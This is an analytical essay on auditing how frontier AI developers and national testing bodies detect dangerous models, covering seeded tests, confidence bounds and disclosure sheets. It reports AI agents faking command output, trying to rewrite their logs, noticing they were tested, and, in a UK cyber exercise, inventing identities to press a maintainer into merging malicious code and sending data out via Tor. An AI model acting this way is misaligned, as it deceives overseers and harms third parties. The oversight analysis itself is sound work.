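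The investigation covered very little of the detection system, though. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July. This left out the warnings in May and June and the detection on 19 July. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the public dates of its internal alerts, although Hugging Face's disclosure provides an outside check on the final events.

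The investigators couldn't question the main model either. OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, though that model had done roughly 5 percent of the activity. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to using that model, and the full report partly supports their objection. In one case, the analysing model failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had no specific evidence that this omission was deliberate.

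More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false output, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators found were crude tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to rewrite the transcripts afterwards, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded. An auditor who works from logs should still insist on at least one set of records that the agents can't reach.

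### Legal duties

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, a few days before the Hugging Face attack. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must hire independent third parties each year to audit their compliance, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general get the full audit reports, and the public gets redacted summaries, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

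The auditors mainly check whether the company follows its own published safety framework. They can't check a promise to notice attacks within a day unless the framework contains one. The law does require the framework to cover how the company identifies incidents and manages risks from internal use, which is where OpenAI's system failed.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The clock starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company that takes six weeks to notice an attack can still report it on time. Showing that six weeks was too long would require an audit of the detection system.

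Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets the law as applying to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based. In principle, that would include a large enough Chinese company.

California and New York have laws on transparency and incident reporting but don't require audits like those in Illinois. California's proposed Assembly Bill 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a registry where AI auditors must enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also give the public a way to report misconduct. The registry would make auditors easier to identify but wouldn't require companies to hire them.

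### Voluntary pledges

The companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording NPR quotes. The word "or" allows a company to use only an evaluator, who might test one model for two weeks and never look at an alert ticket. The companies have until December to hire auditors, but they still choose who does the work, and a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks no law.

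On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

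Other evaluators work under tighter terms, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. "Embedded evaluator" can therefore mean quite different things, so readers have to check the terms of each arrangement.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including one about whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that worked against it.

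That is close to a proper audit of one part of a detection system. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems to be right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs.

OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but another of Apollo's publication terms could greatly limit what it reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had told her to ignore an alert, and there was no written record, Apollo might only be able to report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

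### Is it worth the cost?

Even the most expensive audits in the proposal cost several million dollars a year, a small expense for the largest developers. For a company that just reaches the Illinois revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue. But the estimates may be too low. METR put the computing cost of its Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000, which OpenAI paid. That amount covered the analysis of roughly one week of activity, yet it already falls within the estimated price of an entire level 1 audit.

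Skilled people may be scarcer than money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but six people could make good progress on checking the one-day claim in a few months if they could choose which alerts to follow.

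### Can anyone audit without agreed standards?

The industry group TechNet objected to the Illinois bill because it would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply doesn't address the concern about subjectivity, because two capable firms could still look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

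Many useful checks don't need a national standard. For example, an auditor can check whether a company noticed an attack within a day. The lack of a standard is a much bigger problem for broad judgements, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, because the science is still immature. Auditors could start with companies' narrow claims while standards bodies work on the rest. Companies might respond by promising very little, so someone would eventually have to set a minimum.

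### Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditors who depended on large clients. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how such dependence could arise in AI. Anthropic will pay Accenture's AI business, Faculty, directly for its evaluation work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

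METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment. But according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts access and free model use from the companies, which can withdraw both. Companies can also set conditions on publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published.

This dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. That is encouraging, but it is one company's choice, and the next company might choose a less critical reviewer. For level 3 audits, Brundage and colleagues would require funding from someone other than the company being audited.

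## How can an auditor tell whether a government's detection system works?

An auditor can read a testing body's procedures, trace old cases through its files, repeat some of its tests, or run seeded tests, which use cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. Reading procedures is the cheapest method but gives the weakest evidence, while seeded tests give the strongest. No national testing body appears to have published the results of a seeded test.

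### Reading the procedures

The auditor first reads the written rules on which models the body asks for, which tests it runs, what score leads to deeper testing and who must be told about a bad result. This takes only days, exposes few secrets and can reveal a serious gap. For example, if no rule covers what to do when a developer refuses access, the auditor can report that without opening a case file.

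The auditor also needs something to compare the rules with. The international network of national testing bodies completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping logs. Those topics would help an auditor judge how well a body runs a test, but they don't include whether a bad result reaches a minister.

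Written procedures are misleading when they describe what an organisation hopes to do rather than what it already does. When the AI Security Institute published its three tiers of testing in 2024, it said they were a work in progress and represented its "ideal end state". An auditor who missed that sentence would have thought the full system was already in place.

An auditor can easily check some procedures against the record. CAISI (2026) says it committed to a list of benchmarks, or standard tests, before it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it couldn't pick the tests that gave the result it wanted. An auditor could compare the date on that list with the date of the first run.

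### Tracing past cases

The auditor takes finished evaluations and traces each one from the raw result to the decision. The auditor should choose the cases, some at random and some because their scores were worrying. Each file should contain the model's raw outputs, every draft of the report, the messages that passed the finding on, and a record of the decision. If a finding changed from "serious" to "moderate" between drafts, the auditor asks who changed it and on what evidence.

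The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 would be a good case for an auditor to trace. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, the two bodies ran only some of their cyber tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

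An auditor would want to know who received the findings in the four days before the weights were due, whether anyone ran the missing tests afterwards, and what changed when CAISI updated the page on 12 August. None of this is on the public page.

Tracing past cases through their files shows whether findings reach the people who can act on them, but it works only for cases that have a file. An auditor using this method can miss a dangerous model that passed the quick automated tests, because its file is short and shows no obvious problems, and will miss a model that the developer never submitted, because it has no file.

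### Repeating a test

The auditor can also repeat the test on the same model, or ask another testing body to do it. A matching result makes it unlikely that the first body invented its score or made a gross error. A different result is harder to interpret, because honest, competent testers also get different results.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises that give some idea of how much results can differ between testers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On a benchmark of school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one. The teams shared code and logs, and found that they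 had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

The gap was wider on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. Britain's institute got a score of 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American one 82.7, mainly because they had put different amounts of work into the instructions they gave the model. If 80 had been a danger threshold, only the American institute would have flagged the model as dangerous, even though none of the three had made a mistake.

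The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), was the largest. It tested agents and had two parts. In the part that Singapore led, two models received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Depending on the language, the larger model behaved safely in about 33 to 57 percent of tasks and the smaller one in about 14 to 35 percent.

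Two other models and a group of people graded the results. One automatic grader disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The automatic graders were usually more lenient. Testing bodies use such graders to save time, but a lenient grader misses dangerous behaviour. An auditor should therefore grade a sample by hand, although the human graders also disagreed with one another on borderline tasks.

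In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking puzzles, then varied the settings one at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one tool did not significantly change the success rate. The choice of puzzles mattered far more. In one group of runs, the same model solved 67.5 percent of one puzzle set and 10.5 percent of the other. On about half of the easier puzzles, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so an auditor who repeats a test once may get a different result by chance.

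The testers also found faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of a broken environment in 13 percent of one model's failed runs and 40 percent of the other's. One puzzle's instructions were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and four of the ten attempts failed because of this error. Seah and colleagues note that the models could still have solved the affected tasks another way, so it is unclear how much the faults lowered the scores.

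UK AISI's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, appears to swap two models' results. It says that "Model F" did worse as the randomness setting rose and that "Model E" was largely unaffected, but the full report says the opposite. An auditor who works only from summaries could repeat such a mistake.

The governments in these exercises were willing to share logs. China isn't a member of the network. The United States is, but it didn't take part in the third exercise, although the cyber part used test software that CAISI had written. CAISI (2026) says it will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

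### Repeating a test without permission

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so a foreign government can test one without permission from the developer or the developer's government.

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since at least September 2025. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then ran its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

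Britain tested the same model with its own tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. The two bodies' results agree closely, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. However, the two bodies are partners and share some software, so they could miss some of the same things.

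Independent tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI estimated about eight months. CAISI's tests included two benchmarks that weren't public, so DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on them. A Chinese official could object that an American agency has an interest in showing Chinese models to be behind. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which partly answers this objection, but outsiders can't repeat the private tests.

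Scores for the same model can differ slightly even within one organisation's work. ExploitBench measures how well a model turns known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on 8 July, but the joint page on Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, listed GLM-5.2 at 24 percent with no explanation for the change. The set-up or scoring probably differed, and an auditor could find out from the logs.

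This evidence shows a foreign government which Chinese models can do dangerous things. To judge China's detection system, that government would also have to know whether the Chinese authorities had noticed those dangers. It has nothing to compare its own results with, because Z.ai didn't report any results of its own on cyber benchmarks and the authorities don't publish their assessments. If China published even a short verdict on each open-weight model, other countries could start counting the dangerous models its authorities had missed.

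Repeat tests can also miss some model behavior. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee isn't a neutral judge, because its report also recommends building an American alternative to those models, but the warning would apply to any country's models.

China has a harder time checking in the other direction, because the most capable American models are closed. One Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, does monitor them. Its platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. An outsider normally gets only the public version of a closed model, with its safeguards on. CAISI ran its capability tests on American models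 with the developers' outer filters switched off, so Concordia could measure a much lower capability than CAISI even if both measured correctly.

### Seeded tests

Repeating a test shows whether a body's result was right for one model. To find out how often the whole system catches a danger, an auditor can run seeded tests, which involve adding cases with known answers to the staff's normal work without telling them and observing how the cases are handled.

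An auditor could add a dangerous answer to a batch of test transcripts to check whether the graders catch it, or send an invented incident report to the official address to check whether it reaches someone who can act. For the most complete test, the auditor could take an open-weight model that other bodies have already tested, rename it, and have a cooperating developer submit it as its own. This avoids creating anything newly dangerous, although experienced testers might recognise the model.

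The auditor has to decide before the exercise what counts as a detection. A high score in a spreadsheet shouldn't count if nobody passed it on. One or two senior officials also need to know about the exercise so that they can stop it before the government restricts a real company because of an invented danger.

### How many cases are enough?

If a system has a true detection rate of p and the seeded cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n cases is pⁿ. A system with a fairly low detection rate can still get a perfect score by luck, so the auditor calculates the value of p below which a perfect score would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound.

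| Seeded cases | Caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 59 | 58 | 92% |

A system that misses a quarter of dangerous models can still catch all ten in a ten-case test. With so few cases, a single miss lowers the 95 percent confidence bound on the detection rate from about 74 percent to about 61 percent. The lower figure is the detection rate p at which the chance of catching at least nine of ten, 10p⁹(1−p) + p¹⁰, equals 5 percent.

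To support a claim that it detects 95 percent of dangerous models, the system would have to catch 59 out of 59 test cases. CAISI had reported fewer than 59 evaluations in total by May 2026, so a test with 59 fake models is unrealistic.

The auditor could seed 59 transcripts or incident reports much more cheaply than whole models, but each would test only one step. If three steps must all succeed for a danger to be detected, and each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chain catches about 86 percent of dangers. A sensible audit might use many small cases to test the separate steps and a few whole models to test the handovers between them.

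### Do the seeded cases resemble real ones?

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble the dangers the system will actually face. Both assumptions are doubtful here.

If all ten cases are variations on one trick, which the system either always detects or always misses, the auditor has in effect run only one case. The lower bound on the detection rate after a perfect score is then 5 percent instead of 74 percent. If the cases use two unrelated tricks, it is 22 percent. Independent cases are hard to make because the same few people tend to write them, and they have the same few open-weight models to build them from.

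The bigger problem is that seeded tests may not resemble real dangers, because an auditor can only seed dangers that somebody has thought of. If a system catches 95 percent of familiar dangers and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, and half of real dangers are unfamiliar, the seeded tests would show a detection rate of 95 percent when the true rate is about 63 percent.

Adding more seeded cases of the same kind wouldn't show whether the system catches other kinds. It would help to have several groups, including people from outside the country, write cases without consulting one another, and to base some cases on real incidents. The auditor should also report only what the evidence supports, such as "the system caught 59 of 59 cases of these four kinds," and not claim that it catches 95 percent of dangerous models.

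### Counting false alarms

A system that flags every model as dangerous will catch every dangerous case the auditor plants, so the auditor also has to plant harmless cases and count how many the system flags.

Even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a testing body examines 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous. If it catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, it will raise about five real alarms and nine or ten false ones, so roughly two out of three alarms will be false. Officials who have to delay a release after each alarm will soon look for reasons to ignore them.

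A small test also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If none of 30 harmless cases sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent at the same level of confidence.

### Weaknesses in the tests

A testing body is also limited by the quality of its tests. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science of testing models was too new for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

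Testers may miss some of what a model can do. CAISI ran its maths tests on GLM-5.2 with instructions that Z.ai had written, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune the tests to each one. An attacker with a few months to spare would do that tuning.

Rare successes are also easy to miss. In the joint assessment, CAISI reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, testers who ran the attack five times would have a 59 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. An auditor could give a few specialists the same model for two weeks and see how far they beat the official score. A large gap would suggest that the body's other scores are also too low.

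A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two English-language cases for one model, and five for the other, in which the agent seemed aware of a simulation. One agent generated a fake identity for a US social-security application and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test overstated the danger. Unrealistic tools caused much of this awareness, so more realistic ones would help. An auditor can read transcripts to check how often it happens, but a model doesn't always mention what it has noticed.

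Tests also go out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and now complete more than 40 percent. Once every model does well on a test, the test can't show which is more capable. In CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, all four models scored between 90 and 100 percent on one set of maths problems, but their scores on a private software test ranged from 41 to 78 percent.

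Findings about particular models can become outdated within weeks. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but by May 2026 it gave that position to DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model in June, and Kimi K3 beat it in July. K3 was still far behind the best American models then, but by November a newer Moonshot model was only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. An audit of a testing body should therefore have an expiry date, and the auditor should check how often the body replaces its tests.

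### When a test causes harm

Testers can reduce some of these weaknesses by making tests more realistic and giving models more freedom. That also makes the tests more dangerous.

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

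In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

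AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned actions on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour, but the actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody was using monitoring built for the exercise. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

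An audit that checked only for compliance could easily have passed this exercise, because open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It has since begun to restrict internet access and add live monitoring, and it is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

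AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the two organisations hadn't yet agreed on the scope. If the review covers AISI's procedures and logs as well as the agents' behaviour, it will come close to an outside audit of one part of a national testing body.

Auditors who repeat cyber tests need the same precautions, especially when they work across a border. If a model on a Chinese auditor's computer broke into an American server, American officials would at first be unable to tell the accident from an attack by the Chinese government.

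## What would each country have to disclose?

Many of the checks described so far depend on material that no government would readily give a rival, such as case files, test questions and models without safeguards. A rival could check a fair amount with less, but only if the testing body first states exactly what it does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, treats verification as a question of technical feasibility and doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Those checks would require each country to make claims about its enforcement that others could prove wrong.

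### Turning an assurance into a claim

"We test advanced models for biological risk" is too vague a disclosure, because it would be true even if a government had only asked one chatbot a single question about anthrax.

The term "advanced models" is vague, so the government has to say which models its claim covers. A limit based on training computation, like the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois law, is easy to state. The government should also say whether the claim covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

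The word "test" is just as vague. Each country would have to disclose what kind of test was run and whether the model's safeguards were on. The date also matters, because a test that starts a month after release can't keep the model from the public.

A bad score then has to lead somewhere. The claim needs a threshold, a person who decides and a stated consequence. After these changes it might read:

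> In 2027 we tested every model that a company in our country trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 30 days before the company released it or used it internally. We ran each model without safeguards on 100 biology tasks written by experts. When a model completed 60 or more, our director told the minister within two working days, and the company held the model back until the minister decided in writing whether to allow it.

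One model above the limit with no test file would disprove this claim, as would a file showing that a model completed 63 tasks and that no one told the minister.

Some governments couldn't honestly claim to test "every model". CAISI, for example, couldn't because it depends on voluntary access. It could instead say that it tested every model that five named companies submitted, and publish the number of models. That claim is much narrower, but it would be more useful to a Chinese official than a promise to test every model.

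Even the precise claim would be worthless if the 100 tasks came from a school textbook. The country would therefore also need to disclose information such as how trained biologists scored on the same tasks, why the body chose 60, and how many seeded cases the body caught.

The disclosure also needs to connect the test to the model that people use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives a useful example of a claim that does this, which is that the model running on a particular set of computers is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in claims that hardware can check. The phrase "certain evaluations" would need the same rewriting as "biological risk".

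### The US-China verification paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, also examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It then discusses three approaches to verifying them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its twelve authors include American, Chinese and European researchers.

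They call the approaches complementary, and the biology claim suggests why. Oversight would presumably involve people reading the test file and asking the director what happened, so on its own it would depend on honest records. Proof could show that a particular test ran on a particular model, without anyone handing over the model, but proof alone could not show that the test was sensible. Infrastructure, such as monitoring equipment in data centres, might reveal a large training run that the company never declared.

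Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Practical arrangements acceptable to both countries, they say, will require more research and testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry.

Some scholars in China want this kind of evidence too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous pre-release tests of a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. She also wants tamper-evident records, not held solely by the developer, of which model ran and what it did. Her proposals make it harder to dismiss the demand for checkable claims as purely American, though they don't show what the Chinese government would accept.

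### What the evidence gives away

The main difficulty is a tradeoff between transparency and security, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes. A government has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping its word, but inspections may reveal more than that. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to examine nuclear weapons may also learn about the country's capabilities and weaknesses.

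The files of an AI testing body have the same problem. A high biology score for an unreleased model shows a rival how far the developer has got. A list of the seeded cases that the body missed would be good evidence of a serious audit, but it would also show attackers what they could get past the body. The transcript of a model correctly answering a dangerous question might prove that the test was realistic, but it could contain part of a recipe for a weapon.

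Harack and colleagues also mention that inspections can expose a bluff. A testing body with an impressive name but hardly any staff might refuse access to hide how small it is, and cite national security as the reason.

The severity of the tradeoff between transparency and security probably depends especially on how sensitive the disclosed information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much the rival can find out on its own. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus protecting his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including trade secrets.

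Disclosing information can be much less risky when a rival already has it. If Chinese intelligence already knows where an American data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, the United States loses little by confirming it. The same goes for a biology score on a model that anyone can download and test.

Even a government that willingly hands over files on its models would find it hard to prove that it has no others. Harack and colleagues recommend starting from declarations, because a rival then only has to find one thing that contradicts them.

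Computing power is finite, which limits how much a country can hide. Suppose a rival knows that a country has a million AI chips, and the country can account for the use of 970,000. A secret project can't have used more than 30,000 of those million chips, but it could also have used chips that the rival never knew about.

### A disclosure sheet

The sheet below is for an imaginary testing body that makes the biology claim. "Auditor" means an independent examiner cleared by the host country to see secrets, who reports conclusions but does not pass on the evidence. "Nobody" means no one except the people who already hold the material.

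| Part | What the body declares | Evidence behind it | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | It looks for models that could give real help with a biological weapon | Founding law, budget, number of testers | Public |
| **Scope: developers** | Which companies it covers and which refused access | Agreements, requests and refusals | Public: names; auditor: correspondence |
| **Scope: models** | Every model above 10²⁶ operations, including internal ones | List of models, computing records | Auditor: all of it; other government: yearly total, six months late |
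| **Scope: exclusions** | Military models fall outside the system | Written exclusion, military models | Public: the exclusion; nobody: the models |
| **Rules: timing** | Testing at least 30 days before use | Dates of delivery, testing and first use | Auditor: every date; other government: number of late tests |
| **Rules: test** | 100 biology tasks, with safeguards off | Subject areas, grading method, biologists' scores | Public |
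| **Rules: questions** | The tasks match the published description | Questions and answers | Auditor: a sample, read on site |
| **Rules: version** | The tested model is the one in use | Model weights | Nobody: the weights; auditor: a code identifying the version |
| **Rules: threshold** | The body set it before testing | The number, the reasons for it, the date | Auditor: immediately; other government: after the year's tests |
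| **Rules: results** | Which models crossed the threshold | Scores and transcripts | Auditor: both; other government: number of models that crossed |
| **Rules: decisions** | The minister decided each case in writing | Signed decisions and earlier drafts | Auditor: both; other government: number of models held back |
| **Rules: warnings** | The body follows up tips from other agencies | Tips, sources and follow-up | Auditor: follow-up; nobody: sources |

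The public version of the claim would leave out the number 60 and say that the body had fixed a threshold before testing began.

The other government would receive a few figures each year. They might show that the body tested 14 models, all on time, that two crossed the threshold, and that the minister held one back. If foreign analysts identified 16 released models above the computing limit, they would know that something was wrong, but they would have to rely on the auditor for nearly everything else.

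Some of the public items, such as a testing body's budget, would be very easy to disclose. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. The figures may refer to different years, but a foreign government shouldn't need to compare news articles to find out a testing body's budget.

Lee and Hedlin raise a harder problem in China, where several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. The internet regulator could fill in one part of the sheet and the industry ministry another. Someone would have to sign the whole sheet, because otherwise a dangerous model could be missing from both parts even if each was accurate. The United States would need the same arrangement, since it splits its testing between the NSA and CAISI.

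### The hardest items

#### Test questions

Publishing a good set of biology questions would give developers something to train on and might tell a weapons-maker which problems to solve. But if outsiders can't read any of the questions, they can't tell whether the test is too easy. A company or foreign government that lets someone else run secret tests on its model also has reason to worry that the questions serve another purpose, such as finding weaknesses to exploit.

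Harack and colleagues suggest using open tests to check secret ones. The body could run its secret test on ten open-weight models that outsiders have already measured with a public biology test. If both tests rank the models in roughly the same order, the secret test probably measures something similar. The comparison couldn't show that the secret test is hard enough to detect capabilities the ten models lack, and a dishonest body could design its test to pass the comparison, so a biologist on the auditor's team would still need to read some of the questions.

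#### Model weights

An auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights, and a foreign government never needs one just to check that a test took place. Anyone who obtains a closed model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the owner can't recall it. The auditor mainly needs to know that the developer didn't submit a weaker version for testing. A cryptographic commitment or supervised access to the model on the developer's own computers can help with that.

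#### Intelligence sources

Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency that a company is training an undeclared model. The agency warns the testing body, which demands the model and finds that it is dangerous. The case would be strong evidence that the system works, but disclosing even the date of the warning might help the company or a foreign government identify the informant.

The foreign auditor might see only that the testing body received a warning in a particular quarter and how it responded. A domestic inspector with a higher clearance could examine the warning's source. The foreign government would have to accept this gap, and a dishonest testing body could exploit it by labelling embarrassing cases as intelligence matters. Harack and colleagues propose allowing a limited number of exemptions and tightening the limit over time. A body that used two exemptions a year and suddenly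 asked for twenty would at least have to explain why.

### Releasing only the facts a claim needs

The sheet follows an idea Amodo calls "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the weights, customer data and test sets stay private. Lawfare describes computational methods for doing this, in which one party runs agreed code on its own private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the version of these methods built into recent chips is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

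Even with secure computing, disclosing some narrow facts would be harmful. If the other government learns that a named, unreleased model crossed the biology threshold, its spies will know which model to steal. The sheet therefore reports only a yearly number, but even that would reveal a lot about a country with a single frontier developer.

Several small disclosures can also together reveal what each would keep hidden alone. Suppose a model's score is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the other government can ask only whether it was above a number of its choosing. Seven questions are enough to find the exact score, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions beforehand and limit how many more they can ask.

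Publishing the threshold also lets a developer aim just below it. The developer could train away just enough biological knowledge that the model completes 58 tasks instead of 60 but is about as dangerous as before.

A developer that runs the test itself can also get under the threshold by luck if it repeats the test and reports only the lowest score. A model with a 60 percent chance of completing each task, independently of the others, will score below a threshold of 60 in about 46 percent of runs. The developer therefore has about an 84 percent chance of getting at least one score below the threshold in three runs, and about a 95 percent chance in five. The testing body should run the test itself or require the developer to report every run.

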